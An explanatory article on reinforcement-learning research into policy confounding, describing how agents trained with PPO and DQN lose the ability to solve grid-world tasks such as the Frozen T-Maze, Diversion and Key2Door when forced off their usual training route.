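# Testing whether a reinforcement-learning agent has learned its task or only its usual route

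## What the test is for and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favors the actions that earned more. Out-of-trajectory (OOT) generalization is the agent's ability to keep solving its task when something makes it leave the route it settled into during training. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) illustrates this with an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies in the printer room. The robot can reach the coffee machine by a corridor or by a longer route through the printer room, so it takes the corridor when asked for coffee. One day something blocks the corridor. The robot goes through the printer room and comes back with a copy of a paper instead of coffee.

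The order was the same as ever and the coffee machine had not moved. But every earlier visit to the printer room had been for a copying job, so a rule like "in the printer room, make copies" had never led the robot to make a mistake. The robot may have learned to bring what people order, or only what works along its usual routes. Nobody could tell which by watching it on an ordinary day, because both kinds of robot do exactly the same things. The test changes how the environment moves the agent, so that it must take a different route that the original environment also allowed, and checks whether it still does its job.

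### The parts of a reinforcement-learning problem

Experimenters have mostly run this test in grid worlds, which are small simulated floor plans made of square cells. The agent moves through them one cell at a time. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, uses a grid world in which the agent can move north, south, east or west. A move that would take the agent off the grid leaves it where it is and gives it a reward of −1.

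We can model the office robot's world as a grid. The robot's *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next: the cell it stands in, the current order, and whatever it is carrying. Its *actions* are the four moves and picking something up. The *transition function* T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. If the floor is dry and the wheels are reliable, these probabilities are all 0 or 1. The *reward* R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. Suppose the robot gets +1 for delivering the right item and −0.01 for every step, so faster deliveries earn more in total.

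These four things make up a *Markov decision process*, written as the tuple (S, A, T, R), where S is the set of states and A the set of actions. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there, provided the state contains everything relevant.

An *episode* is one complete run, here from order to delivery. The *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions the agent passes through in that episode, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and "route" is the everyday word for it. The *return* is the sum of the rewards collected on the way:

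G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; at γ = 1 the return is the sum of the rewards. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return, J(π), the average of G(τ) over the trajectories that the policy produces.

In a made-up example, the round trip for coffee takes 10 steps by the corridor and 16 through the printer room. With γ = 1, the robot earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 by the corridor and 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 through the printer room. Both routes deliver the coffee, but the difference of 0.06 is enough to make a well-trained robot take the corridor every time.

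Blocking the corridor changes one entry in the transition function, so the move that used to lead into the corridor now leaves the robot where it was. The states, actions and rewards stay the same. The *training environment* is the one in which the agent learned, and the *altered environment* is the version with the blocked corridor. Experimenters test the agent in the altered environment with learning switched off.

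Often an agent does not see the whole state. Suppose the robot hears the order once, at the desk, and afterwards senses only its location. The problem is now *partially observable*, and the robot has to keep the order in some kind of memory. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, write the policy for such a problem as a function of the history of observations and actions, hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). The full history can serve as a Markov state, since it includes everything the agent has observed and done. But the number of possible histories grows very fast with their length. Four moves already give more than a million action sequences ten steps long, and no agent can learn a separate response to each. The usual workaround is to give the agent a stack of its recent observations. Whether it uses the older ones depends on training.

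### Why a network can drop an input and a table cannot

The simplest way to store a policy is a lookup table with one row for each state. "Printer room, order is coffee" and "printer room, order is copies" are separate rows, and the table cannot merge them by itself. A thousand copying jobs will therefore adjust the copying row and leave the coffee row unchanged. The coffee row may still be wrong, because if the robot never entered the printer room on a coffee order, the row still holds its initial value.

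Tables become impractical once a state has many variables, since thirty yes-or-no variables make over a billion rows. Most current agents therefore use a neural network, which takes the variables as inputs and computes the action probabilities with one shared set of weights. If the weights that carry the order shrink toward zero in the part of the computation that deals with the printer room, both orders produce the same output there, and the network has in effect dropped that input. This usually helps, because a robot that responds the same way whatever the colour of the carpet needs far less experience than one that learns each colour separately. But training can also remove a variable that the task needs, if the agent's own routine has made that variable look redundant. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding.

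### Where the training data comes from

How easily this happens depends partly on which policies gathered the network's training data. *On-policy* training uses only data that the current policy has just gathered. *Off-policy* training can also use data from earlier versions of the policy or from other policies. Suau explains that this mixture gives off-policy methods a broader range of trajectories, so a coincidence that holds along one trajectory is less likely to hold along all of them. The *Bad Habits* experiments use one algorithm of each kind.

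PPO (proximal policy optimization) is on-policy, meaning it learns from data collected with its current policy. After running that policy for a batch of steps, it raises the probability of the actions that turned out better than expected. It limits how much one update can change the policy, and after a few passes over the batch it discards the data and collects more.

DQN (deep Q-network) is an off-policy method that trains a network to estimate the Q-value of each action in a given state, which is the return that will follow from that action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it acts at random to explore. The share of random actions usually shrinks as training goes on.

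The *replay buffer* stores past steps, from which DQN draws its training data. New steps replace the oldest, so a large buffer holds experience from many earlier policies, while a small one soon contains little besides the agent's latest routine.

### Why the ordinary score does not settle the question

Researchers usually evaluate a trained agent by running it for more episodes and averaging the returns. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, researchers hold some examples back for the test. But they often test a reinforcement-learning agent in the same environment it trained in, where it repeats the trajectories it produced at the end of training, so the test episodes contain hardly anything new.

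Running more episodes would not help either, because the expected return J(π) depends only on what the policy does in the states it visits. If two policies π₁ and π₂ behave identically in every state that either one reaches, they generate the same trajectories with the same probabilities. J(π₁) therefore equals J(π₂), however much the policies differ in the rest of the building.

Two versions of the robot could behave identically until the corridor is blocked. One checks the order wherever it is. The other checks it only at the desk, to choose a direction, and then does whatever is usually needed in the room it is in. With the corridor open, both earn 0.90 on every coffee order and match each other on copies, so their scores don't distinguish them. When the corridor is blocked, the first robot earns 0.84 because the detour is longer. The second stops at the printer, delivers the wrong thing,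 and ends slightly below zero.

The right baseline for an agent's return in the altered environment is the best return that any policy could get there. A longer walk lowers the return even for the robot that checks its orders, so a drop from the score in the training environment is weak evidence that an agent has learned only its usual route.

A similar problem occurs in machines much closer to practical use than a grid-world robot. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports on policies trained to race drones through a series of gates. Policies trained on one track effectively memorized a single trajectory. When the experimenters added a gate along the path such a policy already flew, the drone crashed. A generalist policy coped with unseen arrangements of gates, but on the three core tracks used for the speed comparison it was 14.52%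 slower than specialists trained on each track separately. Ranking these policies by lap time on their home tracks would therefore have put the memorizers first. This test is related to the robot's but differs from it, because the extra gate changed what the drone observed without pushing it onto another path. Still, the result is evidence that the gap between score and skill is not limited to toy mazes.

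### Where the test comes from

Suau, Matthijs Spaan and Frans Oliehoek, all then at Delft University of Technology, posted *Bad Habits* as a preprint in June 2023 and presented it at that year's European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning. They cite earlier reports of this behavior, in which agents picked their actions by a game's timer, their own body posture or the sequence of actions they had just taken, all of which work well enough while the policy stays fixed. *Bad Habits* adds a common explanation, with definitions and proofs, and a set of small mazes designed to bring out the failure. Suau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete answer for how to prevent it.

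A revised version, which uses states in the mathematics where the preprint used histories, appeared in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2024. Suau and colleagues presented it that August at the first Reinforcement Learning Conference, where it won an Outstanding Paper Award for scientific understanding. The winners' own institute, ELLIS Unit Delft, credited the paper with furthering understanding of why agents struggle in new situations in a news item, *Outstanding Paper Award on Scientific Understanding in RL* (2024). Suau, by then at the company Phaidra, wrote the sequel, *Breaking Habits* (June 2025), alone. It examines how one common ingredient of on-policy training affects the habit, and it reuses the earlier mazes.

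The meaning of OOT generalization has shifted slightly. In the preprint, Suau and colleagues describe it as a learning objective, under which the agent should pick up only on correlations that stay stable whatever policy it follows. In the sequel, Suau describes it as generalizing across alternative trajectories within the same environment. A detour measures only what the agent can still do, which is the newer meaning. Working out what the agent relies on, as the older meaning requires, takes a further inference. Here, OOT generalization has the newer meaning, that the agent can solve the same task in the same environment when made to follow a different route from its usual one.

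Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means performing well on data unlike the training data. Suau et al. treat OOT generalization as a special case of this problem, which they say usually involves different rewards, observations, or transition dynamics. In their OOD examples, the same office robot is asked to find its way around when the floor is wet, or to fetch a glass of water. It has never done either, so a failure could simply mean that it lacked the experience. Lack of experience can't explain a failure in the printer room, because the robot has experience of both the room and fetching coffee, and only had to retain the order on the way through. Suau et al. grant that a blocked corridor is also a changed environment, but answer that the way through the printer room was open all along.

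## How a fixed route makes needed information look unnecessary

The office robot hears its order at the desk and has to remember the order if it ends up in the printer room. Suau and colleagues reduce this situation to a maze, which they call the Frozen T-Maze after a patch of ice they add for the test. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that identifies which of two goals at the far end will earn it a point. It loses a point if it reaches the other goal. After the start, the agent observes only its location, although it can remember earlier observations.

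A trained agent moves up at the start if the signal is green and down if it is purple, then walks straight to the matching goal. After the first step, anyone who knows where the agent is can work out which colour it saw, so the agent doesn't have to carry the colour in memory all the way to the end.

### From exploration to habit

Early in training the agent acts more or less at random, so it reaches the upper path as often after purple as after green. The colour can't be inferred from the agent's location, and if the agent forgot the colour it would pick the wrong goal half the time. As training goes on, the agent settles on one policy and its trajectories become less varied, until it takes the upper path after green in nearly every episode.

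The more often the agent's path matches the signal, the less it gains from remembering the colour, as a made-up example shows. Suppose both colours are equally common and the agent takes the matching path with probability p. Then a fraction p of its visits to the upper path follow a green signal. If it forgets the colour and always heads for the green goal from there, its average reward at the goal is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If it remembers, it can always earn 1, ignoring the extra steps for crossing over. The same holds for the lower path, so memory adds 2(1 − p) points per episode, which is 1 point at p = 0.5, 0.2 at p = 0.9, 0.02 at p = 0.99 and 0 at p = 1.

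An agent could retain a memory that adds nothing to its reward, so something must also gradually erase it. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau points out that once the policy has narrowed, all the samples in a training batch that look alike to the agent may come from a single state. On the upper path, that state is always "upper path, green". Because the network shares its weights, each update that makes the agent more likely to head for the green goal can strengthen its response to the location as well as to the colour. The batch contains no samples of "upper path, purple" to correct this. The updates also make the policy more repetitive, which narrows the next batch further, and Suau calls this a vicious circle. Once the policy has driven the probability of some actions close to zero, correcting the error would take an infeasible number of samples.

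Suau and colleagues relate the loss to a known weakness of neural networks, which tend to forget what they learned earlier when they train for a long time on new data. Here the new data is the same few trajectories, repeated. The researchers expect the habit to form mostly at the end of training, because a policy that is still changing has no settled route for the network to rely on.

Whether the agent can safely forget the colour also depends on which route it happens to settle into. It can do so only if the green and purple paths never overlap. The maze has other shortest paths, and on some of them the agent would walk through the same cells after either colour before turning off, so it would still need the colour at the fork.

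### What a state representation has to keep

Suau and colleagues describe each state as a combination of values of a set of variables F = {F¹, F², …}. A Markov decision process written this way is called *factored*. The maze is partially observable, so F is the whole history. At step 8 the history contains nine locations, eight actions and nine signal readings, for a total of 26 variables. All the signal readings except the first are dummy values.

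A *state representation* Φ keeps some of these variables and discards the rest, and Φ(s) is what remains of state s. States with the same Φ(s) form an *equivalence class*, written {s}^Φ. An agent that uses Φ treats all states in a class as the same state.

The representation is *Markov* if two conditions hold for every state s, every action a and every next state s′:

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

Σ T(s″ | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a), summing over all s″ in {s′}^Φ

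The first condition requires an action to earn the same reward in every state of a class. The sum in the second condition is the probability of landing anywhere in the next class, and it must depend only on Φ(s) and the action. If both conditions hold, Φ(s) is enough to predict each action's reward and the next value of Φ, whatever policy the agent follows.

A representation that keeps only the agent's starting location and the first signal isn't Markov, because it leaves out the agent's current location. Keeping the first signal, the current signal reading and the current location is enough, but the current reading is unnecessary. Removing it leaves ⟨x₀, lₜ⟩, the first signal and the current location. This Markov representation is *minimal*, because removing either variable would break one of the conditions. Some problems have several minimal representations, for example when two variables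 carry the same information. A variable that appears in none of them is *superfluous*. In the maze at step 8, 24 of the 26 variables are superfluous.

### What a single policy lets the agent drop

The Markov conditions cover every state, including those the agent never enters. Suau and colleagues therefore define a weaker version that covers only S^π, the set of states the agent visits under policy π. A representation Φ^π is *π-Markov* if the two conditions hold for these states and for the actions the agent might take there under π. It is *π-minimal* if no variable can be removed without breaking this weaker requirement. In the extreme case where the policy keeps the agent in one place, the π-minimal representation is empty. The agent's location and reward never change, so it needs no variables to predict them.

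Proposition 1 in *Bad Habits* states that, for any policy π and any minimal representation Φ*, there is a π-Markov representation that uses only variables from Φ*, and that in some cases it uses fewer of them. Such a representation always exists because Φ* meets the conditions in every state, including those that π visits. It can use fewer variables when, for example, only one action leads to a certain state and the policy never takes it. The agent then never visits that state, so it doesn't need a variable that matters only there.

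In the maze, the optimal policy never takes the upper path when the signal is purple. From the first step onward, the location alone is π-Markov, so the agent doesn't need the signal x₀. It still needs the signal at the starting cell, because both colours occur there.

Suau and colleagues argue that the states visited by an optimal policy, in particular, tend to contain a lot of redundant information, especially where earlier actions strongly influence later states. The agent used the colour to choose its path, so its position now carries the same information. Good policies, and not only bad ones such as staying put, can therefore use fewer variables than a minimal representation, even though that representation contains only what the task needs.

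Proposition 1 shows that a smaller representation would be enough, but it does not guarantee that training will find one. In the maze experiments, PPO agents did come to ignore the colour after the first step.

### The policy as a confounder

Suau's doctoral thesis, *Leveraging Factored State Representations for Enhanced Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), introduces confounding with a standard example. In a group of children of different ages, those with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more time to learn. Age is the *confounder*, a third variable that influences both foot size and reading ability and makes them correlate. The correlation is *spurious*, meaning that neither variable causes the other.

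Something similar happens in the maze. The reward at the end depends on the goal the agent reaches and the colour it saw. If the agent acts at random, the colour doesn't affect where it goes. Under the optimal policy, the colour determines the first action and therefore every later location. Because the colour now influences both the location and the reward, the location predicts the reward better than it would through its own effect alone. Strictly speaking, the colour plays the part of age here, and the policy links it to location. But Suau and colleagues call the policy itself the confounder, because it influences both current and later variables and can change how they correlate.

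Their Definition 9 turns this into a criterion. A representation Φ is *confounded by* policy π if, for some state s, next state s′ and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or

Pr^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a)

The left-hand sides describe what happens in the states with this value of Φ that the agent visits when it follows π. The *do-operator* on the right, which comes from causal inference, stands for an intervention that sets the variables in Φ(s) to the given values. The discarded variables can then take any values that the equivalence class allows, including combinations that π would never produce.

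A representation that keeps only the agent's location can seem to predict the reward at the green goal. The trained agent goes there only after a green signal, so an observer who watches it sees a reward of +1 every time. If the observer instead places the agent there by hand, the reward may be +1 or −1, depending on the signal's colour. The policy has confounded the representation because watching and intervening give different results.

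By Theorem 1, if a π-Markov representation Φ^π uses only some of the variables of a minimal representation, then π has confounded it. Suau and colleagues prove this by contradiction. They assume that π has not confounded Φ^π. Intervening then makes no difference, so the reward that Φ^π predicts in the visited states is also correct in every other state of the same class. This is the first Markov condition, and the same argument for transitions gives the second. Φ^π would therefore be Markov for all states and policies. But by the definition of minimality, no representation that uses a proper subset of a minimal representation's variables is Markov, so π must have confounded Φ^π.

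The proof depends on "not confounded" covering every state and action in the problem, including those that π never produces. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau writes that, strictly speaking, only a Markov representation meets this standard. He renames such representations *causal state representations* because they have to include every variable that governs rewards and transitions.

### A clock in place of a location

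In the maze, the agent's habit leaves it with only part of the information it needs. The agent can also come to rely on information irrelevant to the task. Proposition 2 in *Bad Habits* shows that a π-minimal representation sometimes contains superfluous variables, which appear in no minimal representation.

Suau and colleagues illustrate this with a grid they call Watch the Time. The agent must walk from a start cell to a goal cell. It receives a reward of +1 at the goal and -0.1 whenever it steps on a pink cell. At every step it observes its location and the number of steps that have passed. The step count has no effect on the task, since rewards and moves depend only on where the agent is. If the agent acts at random, the only way to predict its reward at step 10 is to look at its location.

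When the agent follows the optimal policy, it starts in the same cell and makes the same moves in every episode, so it is always in the same place at any given step. The step count alone is then enough to predict every reward and transition and to choose every action, which makes it a π-Markov representation. The agent can ignore its location, even though it can see it at every step. This holds only if the environment and the policy are both deterministic, because with randomness in either, the step count would no longer determine the location.

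An agent that relied on the clock could choose its moves without using its position. If something held it in place for one step, it would make every later turn one cell too early and might walk through the pink cells it had always avoided.

Suau and colleagues took the idea for this grid from a finding in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In that paper, Song, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving right, and tested them on 11 unseen levels. They then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, as well as clouds and textures in the background. Both the timer and the clouds track progress through the level, the clouds because the background slides backward as the character runs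 forward.

Song and colleagues trained an agent on the scoreboard alone, with the rest of the picture removed, to see how well it could do using the timer. It still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. They also trained agents on the full picture with a black rectangle over the scoreboard, and these did better on the unseen levels. The average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network architecture and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, against a standard deviation of 40 between training runs. Relying on the timer had therefore made agents generalize somewhat worse. But test rewards were still modest after the gain of about 10%, so the timer was probably only a small part of what kept the agents from generalizing.

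Song and colleagues tested on new levels, so the failure they found is one of out-of-distribution generalization in the wider sense. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports an experiment closer to Watch the Time. An agent in a deterministic game received only the frame count as input, and it failed when it started from initial states that were not used in training.

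### Grouping states by policy on purpose

Suau and colleagues treat policy-dependent representations as a hazard, but other researchers have built them deliberately. The Markov conditions correspond to an older idea called *bisimulation*, under which two states are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent states with the same probabilities. A bisimulation metric turns this into a distance, which is zero for equivalent states. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, argues that the metric is too pessimistic because it counts actions that no sensible agent would choose. In his example, two states have the same optimal value, 10K, where K is the size of a reward. The metric puts them 10K apart because the good action is labelled a in one state and b in the other.

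Castro's alternative, *on-policy bisimulation*, compares two states by the average reward and the transitions that follow when the agent acts according to π. If π never chooses an action, that action doesn't count. He proves that the new distance d^π limits how far two states can differ in value under the policy:

|V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d^π(s, t)

Here V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. If the distance between the two states is zero, they have the same expected return as long as the agent keeps to π. This guarantee is useful for evaluating or gradually improving one particular policy.

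Suau and colleagues describe Castro's on-policy bisimulation relation as similar to their π-Markov representation and warn that grouping states in this way may lead to poor OOT generalization. But Castro's relation ignores only the actions that the policy doesn't take, and still compares all states, including those the agent never visits. In the maze, an agent that ignores the colour could be one step from the green goal. Its next move earns +1 if the signal was green and −1 if it was purple. On-policy bisimulation keeps these two states apart, while a π-Markov representation may merge them, because the purple case never occurs under the optimal policy. In practice this difference could disappear if the distance were learned only from the agent's own trajectories, which would contain no data on the purple case.

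### Correlations that the designer plants

The robot that brings back copies instead of coffee also resembles a better-known failure, in which an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes several examples. In the main experiment, an agent runs and jumps through the levels of a game called CoinRun to reach a coin, which during training is always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Another agent, trained in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner, still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

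In these experiments, the designers created the correlation. The coin is next to the end wall before the agent moves, so an agent acting at random would find it there too. In the Frozen T-Maze, by contrast, a random agent reaches the green goal as often after purple as after green. Location and colour become correlated only once the agent's policy responds to the colour. One way to tell the two cases apart is therefore to check whether the correlation exists under random behaviour.

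The difference affects the remedy. Langosco and colleagues could weaken the false lead by changing the levels, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. Random variation doesn't always help this much. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained on randomized grid worlds still learned the wrong goal. Agents did better when the training method selected levels on which they fell well short of the best possible result, though even this did not always work. In the Frozen T-Maze, both colours already occur, but the training data has no purple episode that follows the upper path, so the trajectories have to vary as well.

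Suau similarly distinguishes policy confounding from confounding in imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying recorded behavior. Such an agent can pick up a spurious correlation from the recordings, but it did not help create that correlation.

Policy confounding and goal misgeneralization have different causes, but the failures they produce overlap. Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal, which is goal misgeneralization, from one that no longer does anything sensible. Policy confounding can lead to either. The robot in the printer room competently makes a copy that nobody asked for, while an agent that relies on the clock may bump into walls. Langosco and colleagues expect goal misgeneralization only if the training environment is varied enough to teach robust skills. Without that variety, they write, agents tend to memorize simple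 sequences of actions, which is close to what happens in Watch the Time.

### When forgetting pays and when it does harm

Suau and colleagues grant that dropping a variable can be an advantage if memory, computing power or data are limited. In the maze, an agent that goes by location alone has one response to learn in each cell after the start instead of two, and it needs no memory once it has taken the first step. The alternative, computing a Markov representation, is typically intractable. Most standard methods instead learn whatever representation helps to maximize the return on the trajectories in the training data.

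Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how often something pushes the agent off its route. If this happens in a fraction q of episodes and puts the agent on the wrong path for its colour, forgetting lowers the average score by up to 2q points per episode, by the same arithmetic as before. Forgetting is the right choice for a robot with very little memory if the corridor never closes, but probably not if it closes once a week. But an agent that has followed one fixed route through the later part of training has learned from data in which q is zero, so it has adapted to a building with no closures, however often they occur later.

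*Explore-Go* (2024) describes the same problem in terms of coverage. A policy that has learned to act optimally only in states along optimal trajectories is likely to overfit to correlations among those states. It may then fail in other states, even ones it could have reached in the training environment.

The shortcut can also do harm when the environment stays the same. Suau and colleagues warn that early policy confounding may prevent the agent from improving its policy further. They hypothesize that it contributes to *primacy bias*, in which agents that train heavily on poor early data never recover.

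*Deep SPI* (2025) gives a small example of an agent getting stuck this way. The agent moves through a toy maze, which it sees as raw pixels, and cannot go back. Each move to the right earns +1, which encourages the agent to always go right. To do better, it has to go up in one particular cell and right in another. A PPO agent's network merged these two cells into a single internal state. From then on, the best policy it could learn was to go right in both, because changing its behavior in one cell would also have changed it in the other. An agent trained with *Deep SPI*'s proposed method, which has guarantees on the quality of the representation, represented the two cells differently and reached a return of about 8.

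## Three grid worlds and how each one forces a different route

An agent that has stopped using a variable still scores as well as before on its usual route, so its training return can't show when the change happened. Suau and colleagues therefore test their agents off the usual route throughout training. They train an agent in the original environment and pause at intervals to run the current policy in both the original environment and the altered one. They switch learning off during these tests so that the agent never learns from them.

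Each pause gives two average returns. Suau and colleagues plot both against the number of training steps, giving one curve for each environment. Training results vary by chance because the network's starting weights and the first actions the agent tries are random. To even this out, they repeat each run with ten random seeds (the numbers that initialize a random-number generator) and plot the mean.

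They run each experiment with both PPO, which is on-policy, and DQN, which is off-policy. Both use plain networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. When the task needs memory, the networks receive a stack of recent observations. In the sequel, Suau reports that each run took less than five minutes on a laptop.

### Frozen T-Maze: ice between two paths

The Frozen T-Maze is a variant of the T-maze, a popular test of memory for reinforcement-learning agents. Each goal is eight moves from the start by the shortest path. The agent observes its location as a row of bits, one per cell, with only the current cell's bit set to 1. Another bit carries the green or purple signal, but only in the starting cell. The agent wins or loses a point at the goal and receives a small penalty for every step. Its usual route is the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, so it no longer needs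 to remember the signal after the first move.

For the test, Suau and colleagues put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze. An agent that reaches the ice on the upper path slides down to the lower path, as if forced to move down twice, and an agent on the lower path slides up in the same way. The goals, rewards and signal don't change, and the agent still observes its true location.

Suppose the signal was green and the ice has just carried the agent to the lower path. If the agent still uses the signal, it crosses back to the upper side, which takes two extra moves. If it goes by location alone, it walks to the purple goal, as it always has on the lower path, and loses a point. The same happens in reverse after a purple signal.

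In this maze, a purely habitual agent therefore goes to the wrong goal every time it slides, so its reward at the goals then averages −1. This makes the test more sensitive than one in which the agent loses track of the colour and has to guess, because guessing would still be right half the time and the rewards at the goals would average zero.

### Diversion: a sign that closes the top row

Suau and colleagues built Diversion to show that an agent can stop using a variable even when it observes that variable at every step. The problem seen in the T-maze can therefore arise even when the agent does not have to remember anything.

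Diversion is a grid of two rows and seven columns. Seven of the observation's eight bits indicate the agent's column and the last indicates its row, so each observation gives the agent's full position and the agent needs no memory. The sequel describes the rewards as +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for reaching a red cell, and −0.01 for every step.

The usual route runs straight along the top row to the goal. The row bit has the same value at every step of this route, so the agent can choose every action from the column alone. Once the policy has settled, the training data contains no examples with the other value. In the T-maze, by contrast, the signal varies from one episode to the next, and the agent uses its location instead.

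In the altered environment, a diversion sign in the middle of the maze forces the agent down to the bottom row. An agent that uses the row bit goes around the sign and comes back up. An agent that ignores the bit treats each cell in the bottom row like the cell above it and keeps moving right.

Suau and colleagues don't say where this leads. Their diagram of the environment shows that after six moves, which is how long it takes to cross seven columns, an observer needs both the row and the column to predict the reward of an agent that acts at random. This suggests that the goal and the red cell are both in the last column, one above the other. If so, the habitual agent walks along the bottom row into the red cell.

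### Key2Door: a different starting cell

In Key2Door, the agent has to fetch a key from the beginning of a corridor and open the door at the other end. In the sequel's description, which is the clearest, the corridor has seven cells, numbered 0 to 6 from left to right, and the agent can only move left or right. It gets +1 for reaching the door with the key, nothing for reaching it without the key, and loses 0.01 for each step. A bit in the observation shows whether the agent has the key.

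During training, the agent always starts in cell 2. The best route is to go left for the key and then right to the door. At the left end of the corridor, the agent may be heading for the key or coming back with it, so it can't choose a direction from its location alone. But on this route it reaches cell 3 only after it has picked up the key. From there, it can ignore the key bit and keep going right.

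Suau estimated how redundant the key bit becomes by running policies of varying quality and counting how often the agent was in cell 6 without the key. When the agent picked the best action half the time, which is random movement when there are two actions, it lacked the key on 16.8% of its visits. When it picked the best action 70% of the time, this fell to 1.8%, and at 90% it almost never happened. The evidence that the key matters therefore nearly disappears from the training data well before the policy is perfect.

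In the altered environment, the agent starts in cell 6, next to the door. It should walk left to fetch the key and come back, which takes four more moves than the same task from cell 2. A habitual agent moves right, reaches the door without the key and earns nothing.

The alteration to Key2Door changes only the starting cell. Every move and reward works as it did in training, whereas the ice and the sign in the other two mazes change the transition function by making some moves lead to different cells. Since the tuple (S, A, T, R) doesn't specify where an episode begins, Key2Door's training and altered environments are, by that definition, the same Markov decision process. Only the T-maze and Diversion have different dynamics when altered, although Suau and colleagues write in general terms that their altered environments do.

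### What changed between the two papers

The sequel reuses all three mazes with a few changes, so its returns are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. It also drops DQN and adds REINFORCE, an older and simpler on-policy method, because its subject is on-policy training.

| | Suau and colleagues, 2024 | Suau, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty per step in the Frozen T-Maze | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Observations in the T-maze stack | 10 | 30 |
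| How the agent can tell that it has the key in Key2Door | From its memory of past locations | From a key bit in the current observation |
| Where training starts in Key2Door | First cell from the left | Cell 2, the third from the left |

The change to the key has the largest effect on what the test measures. In the 2024 version, the observation shows only the agent's location, so the agent has to remember whether it has already been to the key. An agent that stops using this information has in effect forgotten it, as in the T-maze. In the 2025 version, the observation includes this information at every step, so a failure means the network isn't using an input it still receives, as in Diversion. The change also affects whether the new starting cell makes a fair test, because an agent that starts next to the door has no past locations to remember.

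### PPO loses the other route and DQN keeps it

The main result of the 2024 paper follows the same pattern in all three mazes. At first, PPO's returns in the training and altered environments rise together. Then, as the agent commits to one route, its return starts to fall in the altered environment but stays high in the training environment. DQN, with a large replay buffer, performs optimally in both environments and still does long after its policy has settled.

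Suau and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no table of returns. In Suau's thesis, which reports the same experiments, the curves cover 100,000 training steps for the Frozen T-Maze and Key2Door and 20,000 for Diversion. The vertical axis labels go from −0.6 to 1.0 for the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, and from −1.0 to 1.0 for Key2Door.

Approximate values calculated from the reward rules, not read from the curves, help in interpreting these scales. If each step carries a penalty of 0.01, the best possible policy earns about 0.9 in each altered maze. A purely habitual agent earns about −1.1 in the T-maze, about the same in Diversion if it ends up in the red cell, and about 0 in Key2Door.

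The axes for the T-maze and Diversion stop well short of −1.1. If they show the whole of each curve, the average PPO agent never became completely habitual. But each curve is the mean of ten runs, and ten agents that each fail in half of their episodes have the same mean as five that always succeed and five that always fail. These cases would need different explanations, and plotting each run separately would distinguish them.

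The runs in the plots may have used a step penalty closer to the sequel's 0.01 than to the 0.1 that both the paper and the thesis give for the T-maze. With a penalty of 0.1, an eight-move run to the right goal would earn only about 0.2, and a ten-move run across the ice would earn about 0. In the preprint, Suau and colleagues note a small gap between DQN's returns in the two environments and attribute it to the 0.1 penalty and the longer path, but a drop from 0.2 to 0 would be DQN's entire return. The plots also have an axis that goes up to 1.0, which would be odd if no agent could earn more than about 0.2. Neither detail proves that the penalty was smaller.

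Anyone who repeats the experiment would do better with the smaller penalty in any case. Two extra moves then lower the return by only 0.02, so a large drop must come almost entirely from wrong choices rather than the longer walk.

DQN's success also shows that the altered mazes are solvable and that a network of this size can solve them from these observations, so PPO's failure must have to do with how it was learning. One obvious difference is the data used for each update. PPO collects 128 steps at a time, which in the T-maze is only about 16 episodes once the agent takes the shortest path. According to the paper, DQN's large buffer holds 100,000 steps, as many as the whole training run, so it still contains the agent's early wandering.

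The comparison is limited because PPO and DQN differ in many ways besides the age of their data, and because Suau and colleagues designed the mazes to bring out the failure. PPO's failure in all three mazes shows that a standard algorithm with ordinary settings can fail this way, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

### Why the rise before the fall matters

If PPO's return in the altered environment had been low throughout, a simple explanation would be that the agent settled on its usual route before it had explored enough, so it might never have learned what to do on the other route. More exploration at the start would then be the natural remedy.

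The agents handled the altered environment better partway through training than at the end, which suggests that they gained some ability to handle the other route and then lost it. The training environment had not changed, and the loss did not show up in their training return. A remedy therefore has to help the agent keep this ability as well as learn it.

But not every rise in return is evidence of this ability. A new agent wanders, and each step lowers its return. As it learns to walk quickly toward the far end of the maze, its return rises in both environments, whether or not it uses the signal. The important measure is how high the return in the altered environment climbs before it falls.

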